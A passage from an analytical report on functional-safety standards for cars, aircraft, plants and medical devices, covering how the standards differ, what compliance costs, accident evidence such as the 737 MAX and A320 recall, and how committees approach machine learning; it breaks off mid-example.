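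MC/DC, a strict measure of test coverage, is easier to avoid in cars than in aircraft. DO-178C requires it at level A, while a carmaker may use another method at ASIL D if it can justify the choice. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is similarly flexible, as it highly recommends MC/DC at SIL 4 but does not require it.

ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard, has weaker rules on assessors than IEC 61508. At SIL 4, IEC 61508 requires the assessor to belong to an independent organisation, but ISO 26262 lets a carmaker assess its most critical software with staff from another department. ISO 26262 requires no functional safety assessment at ASIL A.

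Carmakers also gained decomposition, a formal way to split a demanding requirement. If two redundant and independent parts can each prevent the hazard, both can meet a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can become two at B, or one at C and one at A, or one at D with ordinary quality management for the other. If A counts as 1 and D as 4, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original level.

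An electronic throttle is a natural candidate. The National Academies' *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics*, part of an American study that followed complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas, describes a common design in which a second processor watches the main one and can cut engine power. If each processor can stop unwanted acceleration alone, a supplier might develop both to ASIL B. The developer has to analyse what could disable both together, as with duplicated channels in a plant. The whole function must still meet the ASIL D target for hardware failures.

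This looks a lot like the claim that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", which Redmill called dangerous as a general rule. IEC 61508's 2010 edition allows something similar for systematic failures, but limits the gain to one level. Combining two ASIL Bs to make a D gains two levels. The scales don't line up exactly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the car committee was more willing to trust redundancy. Decomposition saves a lot of money when one half is a large, complicated program and the other is a small monitor.

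### Plants, machines, trains and medical devices

Other industries made their own trades, and the table gives one of each kind for each standard.

| Standard | Kept from IEC 61508 | Loosened | Tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, cars | Techniques graded by level | In-house assessor allowed at the top level | Customer and supplier must divide the safety work in writing |
| IEC 61511, process plants | SILs and their failure targets | A good record in use can justify a device | Designers should avoid needing SIL 4 |
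| ISO 13849-1, machines | Limits on dangerous failures per hour | Standard layouts and charts can replace a full reliability model | Covers hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical controls |
| EN 50128, railway software | Techniques graded by SIL | SIL 4 treated much like SIL 3 | Some techniques are mandatory |
| IEC 62304, medical software | More rigour where harm could be worse | No failure rate or coverage target | Classification assumes that the software will fail |

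The process industry's main concession is "prior use". A plant owner may install a sensor or valve that was not developed under IEC 61508 if it has performed well in similar service. Reliable Plant's *Functional safety comes of age with IEC 61511 revision*, which covers a discussion among committee members and other specialists, reports that the rule has caused a lot of debate and that some people consider it open to interpretation. One of the specialists, Aart Pruysen of the equipment maker Emerson, argued that only the owner can make the claim, because only the owner sees many of the conditions in the plant. He added that it was also a question of who would be liable after an accident. His argument is sound, but it also keeps that liability away from companies like his. IEC 61511 is stricter than IEC 61508 about SIL 4. A designer whose calculation calls for SIL 4 should first look for a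 safer process or add other protection, so that no single system has to be that reliable.

ISO 13849-1 grades the safety controls of machines in performance levels from a to e, and e corresponds to SIL 3. It grew out of an older European standard that sorted circuits into categories by how they behave when something breaks. Machine builders, often small firms, can pick a familiar circuit layout from these categories, look up the quality of its parts and read the performance level from a chart.

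The tables in the 2011 edition of the railway standard, EN 50128, list nearly the same techniques for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, and for SIL 1 as for SIL 2, so the four levels work more like two. In return, the committee made some techniques mandatory, a grade that IEC 61508's tables don't have. It also specified which roles the same person may not hold. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, keeps this approach and allows more scope for iterative software development.

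IEC 62304 is more loosely related to IEC 61508, since IEC doesn't require medical equipment that follows its own medical standards to use IEC 61508. The classes in IEC 62304 run from A, where no injury is possible, to C, where someone could die or suffer serious injury. The original 2006 text tells manufacturers to set the probability of a software failure at 100% when they choose the class. This avoids a problem that critics saw in SILs, because manufacturers don't have to claim to know how often the software will fail. They can still lower the class by adding protection outside the software.

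### Why carmakers comply

American regulators do not ask carmakers how they develop software. Federal standards require features such as brakes and airbags and set minimum performance for them, but each manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, according to the National Academies. The European Union asks for more, including evidence of certain tests and safety analyses before it approves a type of car, but it has not made ISO 26262 a general condition of approval. Electronic Design's *Software Process Standards Ensure Safe Transportation* contrasts carmaking with aviation, where designated representatives can veto a product. No authority could keep a car off the market because its software did not comply with ISO 26262. Yet manufacturers adopted the standard quickly, according to Automotive IQ's *Car safety*.

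Carmakers buy most of their electronics from suppliers and write ISO 26262 into the contracts, so suppliers have to follow it. The standard helps carmakers by requiring customer and supplier to agree in writing who does which safety work. Many carmakers also rate suppliers' development processes under a separate scheme, Automotive SPICE. *Knowledge and skills requirements for the software design and testing* (Zabavnik, Riel and colleagues, 2019) reports that the major carmakers use these ratings to decide who may supply them. It also reports that smaller companies have serious difficulty adopting the required processes because they cannot find enough trained engineers.

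Carmakers worry about being held liable in court. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. It can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which lawyers call the state-of-the-art defence. A published standard makes this defence harder to use, because a company that skipped a known analysis can hardly say that nobody could have found the fault. Following the standard does not guarantee success either, since Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2009, in a case about airbags that inflated without a crash, that doing what is customary in the industry may not be enough. The EU's new directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, keeps a version of the defence and expressly covers software.

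The American case cited most often is *Bookout v. Toyota*. In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry when the car sped up and would not stop. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota blamed driver error. NASA engineers who examined Toyota's throttle system for the government reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that would explain such accidents.

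The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had access to the source code and told the jury that he had found one. He said corrupted memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle, and the monitoring software might not notice. He also counted more than 80,000 violations of MISRA's rules for C. In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, which allowed punitive damages, but the parties settled before the jury set an amount. That December Toyota entered settlement talks over hundreds of similar claims.

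The verdict does not prove that software caused the crash, since nobody could reproduce the failure in that particular car. The case was settled, so it sets no binding precedent. ISO 26262 did not exist when Toyota built the Camry, and no law required Toyota to follow MISRA. But carmakers were alarmed that an outsider could read their code line by line and compare it with the industry's own voluntary rules in front of a jury.

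Liability can't explain why the committee wrote such a long standard, because it had already written it by 2013. Carmakers and suppliers produced about 1,000 requirements even though no certification authority could reject their text. This is better evidence than DO-178 that industry expertise can generate strict rules by itself. But expertise was not the only possible cause. The National Academies list litigation, warranty claims and brand damage among the pressures manufacturers already faced, and the drafters knew that courts might one day use their text as a benchmark.

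### The next edition

The second edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, extended the standard from passenger cars to trucks, buses and motorcycles. ISO is now working on a third edition, and national bodies began a 12-week vote on the draft of Part 8 on 14 October 2026, which ends in early January 2027 (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, 2026). UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027, which still looks possible if the vote goes well.

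The draft exempts systems already in production or under development when the new edition appears, so carmakers have secured the protection for existing products that plant owners wanted in the 1990s. The draft still excludes what ISO calls nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. An emergency brake that never malfunctions but fails to recognise half of all pedestrians could satisfy ISO 26262. A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with that problem.

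### Weaker requirements or different products

Fowler thinks some sectors lost sight of the main point of IEC 61508. In 2015 he compared railway and air traffic practice with the standard's basic principles and found parts of that practice "wholly inadequate", because engineers concentrated on how reliable a safety system was and neglected how much risk it removed. ISO 26262 is open to the same objection because it excludes nominal performance.

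Most of the changes, however, suit the products. It makes sense to account for the driver in a car and for a relief valve in a plant. A small machine builder would find a chart easier to use correctly than a reliability model. Several committees also added requirements that IEC 61508 lacks, so saving money was probably not their only aim.

The car standard is weaker than IEC 61508 mainly in its rules on who checks the work. A carmaker rates its own hazards, on scales that experts interpret differently, and can use its own staff to assess the result, so the first outsider to examine the ratings may be an expert witness in a lawsuit. IEC 61508 also leaves a lot to the company, but it requires an independent organisation to do the assessment at SIL 4, and a plant inspector may ask questions later.

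Automation will remove one of the more generous allowances without any change to the standard's text. As *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* points out, drivers who are not driving cannot help control a failure, so some systems will move to higher levels. In a car with no driver, a potentially fatal malfunction in an everyday situation is ASIL D unless other people can get out of the way.

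## What compliance costs and why industry accepted it

Carmakers prefer lower safety levels because they cost less to meet, but it is hard to find out how much less. Most of the evidence on cost comes from aviation, and much of it is opinion rather than companies' financial records. It still gives a fair idea of which requirements companies met only because they had to.

### What the industry told the FAA

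By the late 1990s the FAA had received many complaints that software approval took too much time and money. It asked an independent team of software and safety specialists whether it could cut the cost without making aircraft less safe. More than 120 people came to the team's first workshop in 1998, and Hayhurst, Holloway and Knight report that the attendees raised over 200 issues.

The team then surveyed the industry. Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999), in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, analysed 292 replies from engineers, managers and FAA-designated representatives at American companies. Respondents rated costs in words such as "small" or "substantial" rather than in amounts of money. The team also asked how much of each activity a company would continue if DO-178B did not require it.

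| Requirement | Called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive | Would do as much, or almost as much, anyway | Called it somewhat or extremely valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% | 57% to 79% |
| Traceability | 55% | 66% | 87% |
| Independent checking | 48% | 59% | 82% |
| Tool qualification | 40% | Under 37% | No figure |
| MC/DC | 74% | 24% | 48% |

(The range for quality assurance covers three separate objectives.)

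Companies were willing to keep doing some of the work they found expensive. More people called traceability costly than called tool qualification costly, yet about two-thirds expected their company to go on tracing requirements through to code and tests. Companies used the links to see what a change would affect and which tests to repeat. For MC/DC, however, 71% said their company would do substantially less of it or none.

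These answers have weaknesses. Companies chose who took part, and respondents could say their employers would do the work anyway without the employers having to do it. About 73% of respondents had also worked with DO-178A, so they may have learned some of what they considered normal practice from that earlier standard.

### Figures for whole projects

The most complete project record comes from a Brazilian company that developed level A software for a fly-by-wire control system between June 2013 and December 2017. The work took 270,560 hours, or 1,780 person-months, and produced about 170,000 lines of code. That is roughly five lines per person per eight-hour day. (An American supplier wrote the low-level software, and the published totals do not make clear whether they include its hours.)

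The company had first estimated the job with COCOMO II, a general formula based on a program's size and ratings of factors such as the team's experience. It expected 1,257 person-months over 31 months, but the project took 54 months, partly because the program outgrew the planned 140,000 lines. With the actual size, the formula gives about 1,560 person-months. Adding the formula's allowance for a tight schedule, which the company had left out of its total, raises the estimate to about 1,780.

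Such a close match must be partly luck, especially as the project did not keep to its tight schedule. But it gives some support to COCOMO II's allowances for reliability and documentation, which DO-178C demands most. The formula multiplied the effort by 1.26 for very high reliability and by 1.23 for very heavy documentation, which together add about 55% to the cost of a similar program with ordinary requirements.

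The percentages quoted in the trade are harder to trust. Electronic Design's *DO-178B* quotes Vance Hilderman, then a vice president at the software supplier Enea, as saying that new suppliers believed the standard added 50% to 100% to development costs, while knowledgeable ones put it at 20%. Hilderman (2014), in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, says that DO-178B had raised software certification costs by 20% to 40%. By then he worked for Afuzion, a consultancy that helps companies with certification. Both sets of figures therefore come from one person with a commercial interest, and they measure different things, since certification costs are only part of development costs.

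For IEC 61508, even the direction of the evidence is in dispute. Ganssle (2012), in *The Cost of Quality*, cites an analysis by O. Benediktsson that challenges the common belief that safety-critical code must be hugely expensive. Myklebust, Stålhane and Haugset (2015) were still studying the question three years later in *Software development cost related to different SILs in an agile development environment*. For ISO 26262, the only signs of cost are indirect, such as small suppliers' trouble finding trained engineers.

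A good measurement would need two similar teams to build the same product, one with the standard and one without. None of these figures comes from such a comparison. Companies mostly predict costs by asking experienced staff, according to *Cost Prediction for V&V and Certification Processes* (Brancati, Pataricza and colleagues, 2015).

### A budget for one program

Suppose a supplier has to write 30,000 lines of code for a cockpit display. Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, has published a range of daily output for each level of DO-178B, based on industry experience. The Brazilian project's five lines a day fall within its range for level A. (The same Eurocontrol study includes other cost models that are less pessimistic.)

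The budget assumes that a person-day costs $1,000, which is just a round number, and the main estimate uses the middle of each range. The share for checking comes from a survey in which ten European avionics companies put verification and certification at 40% of a project's budget on average. The budget applies that 40% to level C because those companies worked at that level most often. It assumes that specifying, designing and coding cost the same at every level, and that only checking costs more at stricter levels.

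| Level | Lines per person-day | Range of total cost | Cost at the middle rate | Share spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 12 | $2.5m to $10.0m | $4.0m | 84% |
| B | 8 to 20 | $1.5m to $3.8m | $2.1m | 69% |
| C | 15 to 40 | $0.8m to $2.0m | $1.1m | 40% |
| D | 25 to 64 | $0.5m to $1.2m | $0.7m | 3% |

The other work probably gets more expensive at higher levels too, so the real share at level A is likely between 40% and 84%. The Brazilian project is consistent with this range, with 12 people on requirements, 45 on coding and 55 on verification. Verification also accounts for 43 of the 71 objectives at level A.

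Going from level B to level A nearly doubles the cost, and the increase has to cover MC/DC and more independent checking. But the cost ranges for the two levels overlap a lot. A fast team could finish the program at level A for $2.5 million, while a slow one could spend $3.8 million on it at level B, so a supplier's experience may matter as much as the level.

The extra cost of the standard depends on what the supplier would have done without it. One specialist estimates that a careful, experienced team can write up to 16 lines a day of embedded software that is not safety-critical. At that rate the display would cost about $1.9 million, so level A would roughly double the cost and level B would add about 14%. The increase over a careless team's costs would be much larger, which may be why people in the industry give such different percentages.

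### Whether AI changes the budget

All of these figures predate today's AI coding tools. The Brazilian project suggests that writing code faster will not save much by itself, because the company already generated code automatically with a qualified tool, and verification still needed the most people. AI could save more by drafting tests, tracing requirements or reviewing documents.

A team that wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it must first qualify the tool. In the FAA's survey, 57% of respondents with qualification experience had found errors in a verification tool by qualifying it, and 44% had found errors in a development tool. An AI system that produces different answers to the same question would presumably be harder to qualify than those tools. If a supplier can't qualify it, engineers have to review whatever it produces, which reduces the saving from using it.

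In the 2026 trial on carmakers' hazard analyses, language models were poor at assigning the safety level, which determines most of the cost, so engineers would still have to do that step. Convincing evidence of a saving would be a drop in the total hours a project takes to win approval, not just faster test-writing.

### Why companies accepted the cost

The need for approval before sale best explains why companies accepted the requirements they disliked most. Few would have chosen to keep up MC/DC or tool qualification at the same level. Even with the rule in force, 13 people with level A experience told the FAA's team that they did not measure MC/DC on either source or object code, though Hayhurst and colleagues point out that the number should have been zero.

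Much of the rest was closer to what companies already did. Of the respondents who knew their company's rating on the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of how well a company manages software development, over 90% put it at level 2 or higher. A well-run company at level 2 or 3 would already have most of the plans, written standards and records of changes that DO-178B requires. But companies with similar paperwork did not necessarily work in the intended order. In another survey for the FAA, 68% of respondents had used some form of reverse engineering, which can mean writing the requirements after the code.

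Companies also found the costs easier to accept because their competitors had to pay them too. The Dutch engineers Kesseler and van de Sluis (1998) wrote in *Safety and commercial realities in an avionics application* that DO-178B provided a worldwide "level playing field". The FAA's survey suggests that companies cared a great deal about this, because the workshop participants' most important complaint was that FAA offices applied the standard differently. Of 52 respondents who had dealt with more than one office, 39 had received inconsistent guidance, and 61% of those said it had caused major extra costs. One respondent feared that inconsistency left "the least safe systems and equipment being the most competitive".

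In the same survey, half of the 77 people who rated their main FAA office said that an office had gone back on a verbal agreement, and a fifth said that one had gone back on a written agreement. The most common explanation was that the FAA's staff had changed. A shared, published standard protects companies from some of these reversals because a new official cannot easily rewrite it.

Many companies wanted more written guidance. For each of eight basic parts of the work, from planning to certification, at least 85% of respondents rated the FAA's guidance as barely sufficient or insufficient. Two-thirds said that the standard's documentation requirements were not excessive. This is strong evidence that companies accepted DO-178B partly because it limited a less predictable cost, but weaker evidence that they liked every requirement in it.

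Customers may have paid much of the cost through higher prices, but the survey didn't cover prices. How easily a supplier could pass on the cost would depend heavily on sales volume. If the supplier in the budget sells 2,000 displays, the $4 million cost of level A comes to $2,000 each, which an airline might hardly notice in the price of an aircraft. If it sells 100, the cost is $40,000 each, which a maker of specialised equipment would find much harder to pass on.

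Compliance probably favoured established suppliers. Respondents from companies with many approvals attributed less cost to quality assurance than those from companies with few, perhaps because companies with many approvals could spread the same staff and systems over more projects. The cost of independent checking also fell with experience. Hilderman's contrast between new and knowledgeable suppliers also suggests that experience lowers costs, but Hilderman is a consultant and has a commercial interest in telling newcomers that expertise will save them money.

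The Dutch team is a partial counterexample. It wrote its plans for DO-178B without outside help, and the plans needed only minor changes, so its engineers concluded that a first-time developer could manage. But the team had worked on satellite software before, its customer knew the standard well, and it had not finished verification when the engineers wrote this. In the FAA's survey, 52% disagreed that there was enough information for interpreting DO-178B. These obstacles gave established companies an advantage, but that does not show that those companies wrote the standard to get one.

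In aviation, there is less evidence that companies accepted the standards because they feared one company's accident would damage the whole market. RTCA gave changes in technology and disputes over the previous text as its reasons for writing DO-178B. The explanation fits fuel storage better than cars. British fuel storage companies agreed on higher standards only after Buncefield, whereas ISO 26262 came before the Toyota verdict.

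Industry accepted different requirements for different reasons. Shared costs and predictable approval are good reasons to want a common standard, but an easy standard would provide them too. The regulator's power to refuse approval is still the best explanation for why industry accepted a requirement like MC/DC, which most companies would have cut back if they could.

### Complaints, smaller programs and delayed changes

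Companies accepted the requirements but still asked for relief. An RTCA task force blamed manufacturers' rising costs on the FAA's failure to keep pace with the growth of aviation. In the FAA's survey, 55% of respondents said they had been made to update documents near the end of a project with changes that did not affect safety or maintenance, and in most of those cases this delayed approval. About 40% said they produced at least some material only for certification, although the researchers thought many of them had misunderstood the rules.

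Some of this pressure reached the committee that wrote DO-178C, whose sponsors wanted a revision "without raising the bar". Pothon reports that companies asked for better guidance on off-the-shelf software and alternative methods, more suitable rules on tools, and a statement in the standard that formal methods were acceptable. Each of these changes could save a supplier work without removing an objective from the standard.

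A supplier can also reduce the amount of software that needs the highest level. The Dutch team was building a module that passed about 100 flight parameters from sensors to cockpit displays. The team assigned the software for pitch, roll and heading to level A, radio position data to level B, and long-term navigation data such as the flight plan to level D.

In the budget example, if only 10,000 of the 30,000 lines handle critical data and the other 20,000 can go to level D, the cost falls from $4.0 million to about $1.8 million, before the cost of keeping the two parts separate. Splitting the code this way is sensible engineering if a fault in the level D part cannot disturb the rest, but the saving of more than $2 million also gives the supplier an incentive to believe that it cannot.

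The cost of approval also affects when companies change their software. Kesseler and van de Sluis had to handle about 150 changes to the system requirements while the customer was still designing the aircraft's displays. They put almost everyone on development and delivered four preliminary versions, which let pilots try the module early. They left formal verification until later so they didn't have to certify each version.

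The team planned to verify the code as it was written but could not, because it had no one left to do the independent checking. It expected the postponed checks to force another version of the software, which might invalidate flight trials the customer had already completed. The team could not tell whether the time saved in development would exceed the delay to certification.

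## Whether the requirements made systems safer

Verification takes up much of a project's budget, so it matters whether it prevents accidents. People often conflate three claims: that the requirements are demanding, that companies follow them, and that following them reduces harm. There is little doubt that DO-178 is demanding, given its long list of requirements and the cost of meeting them. Aviation companies mostly follow it because delegated reviewers examine their evidence, although some people with level A experience told the FAA's survey team that they did not measure MC/DC. It is much harder to establish whether following the requirements reduces harm.

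### What the aviation record covers

Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, counted over 22,000 certified jets in service and noted that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure. He called this "a comforting and surprising result".

Bloomfield and Rushby split the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, including requirements validation and verification. In requirements validation, engineers check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. In verification, they check that the specification and the finished program satisfy those requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby report no modern aircraft accident due to a failure of verification, and trace all the failures to requirements validation or earlier steps. The methods behind this record are fairly elementary, mainly code reviews, static analysis (examining code without running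 it) and testing.

People also repeat the claim in a looser form. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which argues that AI regulation should borrow from aviation, says that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. Software has still helped to cause crashes, though a reader could easily conclude otherwise. Engineers do not say that a program has failed when it does exactly what a bad requirement specifies. Daniels gives the example of a Lufthansa A320 that ran off the runway at Warsaw, where the software correctly carried out requirements that were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. He found the same pattern in most of the incidents in a published compendium.

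### Four cases

| Event | Outcome | Step that probably failed | Does DO-178 cover that step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia Airlines 124, Boeing 777, 2005 | Uncommanded climb, safe landing | Software requirements | Yes |
| Qantas 72, Airbus A330, 2008 | More than 100 people injured | Design of the logic for rejecting bad data | Unclear |
| Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | 346 people killed | Hazard analysis and system requirements | No |
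| JetBlue 1230, Airbus A320, 2025 | 22 minor injuries | Not yet known | Depends on the finding |

The 737 MAX is the clearest case. A team could have met every objective in DO-178C and still delivered the aircraft's MCAS software, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and that sensor was wrong in both crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes typical but egregious, because nobody had dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. DO-178C excludes all safety analysis from its scope, as Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, and leaves that work to a separate guideline, ARP4754A.

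The Malaysia Airlines case reflects less well on the standard. According to the US National Research Council's report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the pilot received warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was about to stall. He disconnected the autopilot and tried to descend, but the automatic throttle made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet. An accelerometer had failed. The unit that processed its readings had recorded the failure in memory, but a software flaw kept it from rechecking the accelerometer's status after the power was switched off and on.

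Some requirements failures fall within DO-178's scope, because DO-178B demands evidence that the software requirements comply with the system requirements. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) concluded that essentially all flight software failures came from improper software requirements and none from programming errors. He thought the weak point was probably the handover between system and software requirements, and some of the flaws were so egregious that he wondered how they had passed.

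One of two anonymous posters on a pilots' forum (Maverick2167 and ignorantAndroid, 2025) wrote that on Qantas 72, a sensor unit produced corrupted data and the main flight computer accepted it even though the other two units disagreed. The poster added that Airbus had introduced this flaw in a hasty fix for another problem. An anonymous post is weak evidence, and this one does not show whether the programmers departed from their specification or followed a bad one.

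### The A320 recall

The most recent case could test the record's exact wording. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped and it lost about 100 feet. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, reports that the autopilot corrected this after four or five seconds and that the event probably occurred during a switchover involving the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control movable surfaces on the tail and wings.

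A month later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A particle flipping a bit in memory is a hardware event, but designers know it can happen and can write software to tolerate it. According to *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), Airbus determined that a recent software release was susceptible to such events.

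Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were involved. Operators had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which updates the emergency order, bans version L104 on those aircraft and accepts version L103+ or other approved replacements. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 American aircraft might need the fix, at three hours' labour, or $255, each, not counting parts. It also warned that the fault could overstress the aircraft and end in "loss of continued safe flight and landing", which is almost exactly how DO-178 defines the consequence of a level A failure.

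Nobody has yet established which step failed. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the American investigators' records, lists the investigation as ongoing and cites Airbus's preliminary concern about the software's design. If the requirements for L104 omitted a protection, the record still holds as Bloomfield and Rushby worded it. If the requirements included the protection but the program lacked it, verification failed in one of the most critical systems on the aircraft. Even then the record might technically hold, because it covers only accidents and NTSB Reports lists this event as an incident.

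Changes to working software are a well-known source of problems. In the thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list was astonished that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". The National Research Council cites a study of American medical device recalls in which 242 were due to software, and in 192 of those, maintenance had introduced the defect. Seven of HSE's 34 incidents also arose from changes after commissioning.

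All four cases also began with a fault outside the software, such as a bad sensor or a suspected flipped bit, to which the software responded badly. On the HETE-2 satellite, too, much of the code that the first tests missed was for handling faults. Fault-handling code rarely runs, so ordinary operation gives little evidence that it works.

### How good level A software might be

Rushby tried to estimate what DO-178B actually delivers. He calls a program perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs, which requires the right requirements as well as correct code. Only an imperfect program can fail, so:

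chance of failure ≤ chance the program is imperfect × chance an imperfect program fails

Nuclear regulators assume the program is imperfect and typically want tests showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators assume an imperfect program will fail, so the risk of failure depends entirely on the chance that the program is imperfect. If the lack of crashes proved a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, DO-178B would have to keep that chance to around one in a billion.

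Rushby was sceptical. The programs involved in known incidents had flown far less than 10⁹ hours, so he thought the real failure rate might be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Manufacturers also test complete systems heavily without claiming credit for it under DO-178B. He thought this testing might by itself keep the failure rate of an imperfect program below 10⁻³. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives 10⁻⁴, or one chance in 10,000 that a level A program is imperfect. That would still be a good result, though 100,000 times weaker than one in a billion. (He admits that the sketch cuts a lot of corners.)

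The crash record gives a lower figure because it includes only the software failures that caused crashes. If 22,000 jets each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 66 million hours a year, so it can have flown no more than about 1.5 billion hours between 1992 and 2014. If software caused no crashes in that time, the arithmetic of failure-free testing would support a rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour with 99% confidence. This is at least 30 times lower than Rushby's rate for software failures, so if both figures are roughly right, something usually stopped those failures from causing crashes.

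### Why the standard cannot take all the credit

Pilots prevented some accidents when automation failed. Daniels cites the Malaysia Airlines pilot's recovery as an example, and worries that aviation has relied on automation less than people suppose. Crews may now be getting worse at handling such failures.

Separate systems also help prevent accidents when software fails. In September 2004 a software fault cut off all voice contact between controllers at a Los Angeles centre and the aircraft they were guiding. The backup failed within a minute. Aircraft came too close to each other at least five times, and the National Research Council credits onboard collision-avoidance equipment with preventing any collisions.

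Rushby lists further explanations that have little to do with the text of DO-178B. Investigators examine accidents and incidents conscientiously, and their findings shape later designs and standards. Airliners resemble each other and change in steps every 10 or 20 years, so a slow committee can keep up with them. Few companies build aircraft systems, most of them have long experience, and Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers. Rushby feared that outsourcing was eroding some of these advantages.

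Even a falling accident rate would not show how much careful verification had helped. Crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground once caused half of all aviation deaths. Rushby reports that an improved terrain warning system has largely eliminated them. That system was possible only with software, which had to work properly, but much of the benefit came from the decision to install the system.

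After a 2014 workshop on how to test such standards, Graydon and Holloway of NASA rejected another researcher's claim that standards have been shown to lower accident rates dramatically. Careful developers might both comply with a standard and build safe systems, without the compliance making those systems safer. Nobody had even measured the correlation between compliance and safety, and anecdotes about lenient assessors suggest that compliance can mean quite different amounts of work.

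Several workshop participants believed that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. If so, a standard might work mainly by keeping weaker companies out of the market or by giving regulators grounds to insist on a safer design. These benefits would depend more on enforcement than on any particular objective.

### Comparing levels and products

A better test would compare software that met stricter requirements with software that met weaker ones. The National Research Council found one published study comparing levels A and B. The study found no discernible difference in the remaining anomalies, many of which were serious and safety-related. Daniels identifies the source as Andy German's static analysis of software for the C-130J transport aircraft.

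The committee took this as a sign that MC/DC does not significantly improve the chance of finding serious defects. Level A also requires more independent checking than level B, so the result is also evidence against the value of that extra checking. But the result comes from one aircraft, and an anomaly in code is not the same as a failure in flight. The study also provides little evidence about levels C and D.

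Experience in computer security shows that demanding assurance work does not always produce results. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars to have Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of software, but the product still had a large number of vulnerabilities. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities before anyone had evaluated it. Microsoft credited practical steps such as analysing likely attacks and running tools over the code. (A member of the committee had taken part in the comparison at Microsoft.) The evaluators had followed the scheme, but it directed them to security features, and many of the vulnerabilities came from coding errors elsewhere.

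Daniels proposed an experiment for DO-178B. One team would take existing open-source software and verify it to level D. Another would verify the same software to level C, then add the work for levels B and A, counting the defects found and the effort spent at each stage. This would show which defects are found at each level, but not how many of them would ever hurt anyone. He wanted the results before anyone cut objectives to save money, because the industry might otherwise drop the one that mattered.

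### Outcome data for IEC 61508

Graydon and Holloway include IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 among the standards whose effectiveness is largely unknown. Aviation at least has a large fleet of similar aircraft and a tradition of investigating every crash. IEC 61508 covers many unrelated kinds of equipment, so an accident count would mean little without data on how many systems followed the standard and how often they had to act.

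Much of the evidence on IEC 61508 comes from accidents. HSE's 34 incidents predate the standard, and Buncefield and Texas City are better evidence about companies that neglected good practice than about companies that followed it. Bishop's SIL 1 program provides a rare direct measurement, but it had not run nearly long enough to support SIL 1. This evidence is less favourable and less extensive than aviation's record.

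IEC 61508's numerical targets allow a direct check. A SIL 2 function that is called on only occasionally should fail on no more than one demand in 100. About 460 real demands without a failure would support that limit with 99% confidence. A company with 460 similar functions, each facing one demand a year, could collect that data in a year. SIL 3 would take about 4,600 demands and SIL 4 about 46,000, which might require a whole industry's records.

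Such a count would cover hardware and maintenance as well as software. To credit the standard, researchers would also need the same count from comparable plants that do not follow it. Companies are reluctant to release this data because competitors or claimants might use it against them. Graydon and Holloway therefore suggest that a trusted broker could pool the records and remove the names.

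## How the same committees have handled machine learning

In machine learning, a learning procedure uses many examples to adjust a set of numbers until the program's outputs are good enough. Engineers don't write out the rules the program should follow. In a neural network these numbers are called weights, and a large network can have billions. Safety committees for aircraft, industrial equipment and cars have all had to decide how to handle software made this way.

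### Where the existing methods break

SAE International, an engineering society that writes aerospace and vehicle standards, has a joint committee on AI with EUROCAE. The committee's 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, lists assumptions behind existing standards: people write the requirements, people design software that other people can understand, and the source code traces back to the requirements.

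A trained network fits these assumptions badly. An engineer can require a camera system to recognise runways but cannot break that down into detailed requirements about pixels, which is usually the reason for using machine learning. A human reader also cannot interpret the network's weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer conclude in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this limits direct tracing from a requirement to its implementation.

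Structural coverage also loses most of its value. Suppose a single artificial neuron determines whether an aircraft is on the ground. Two wheel sensors each report 1 if they detect weight and 0 if they don't. The neuron adds the two readings and a learned number called the bias, and reports "on the ground" if the total is above zero.

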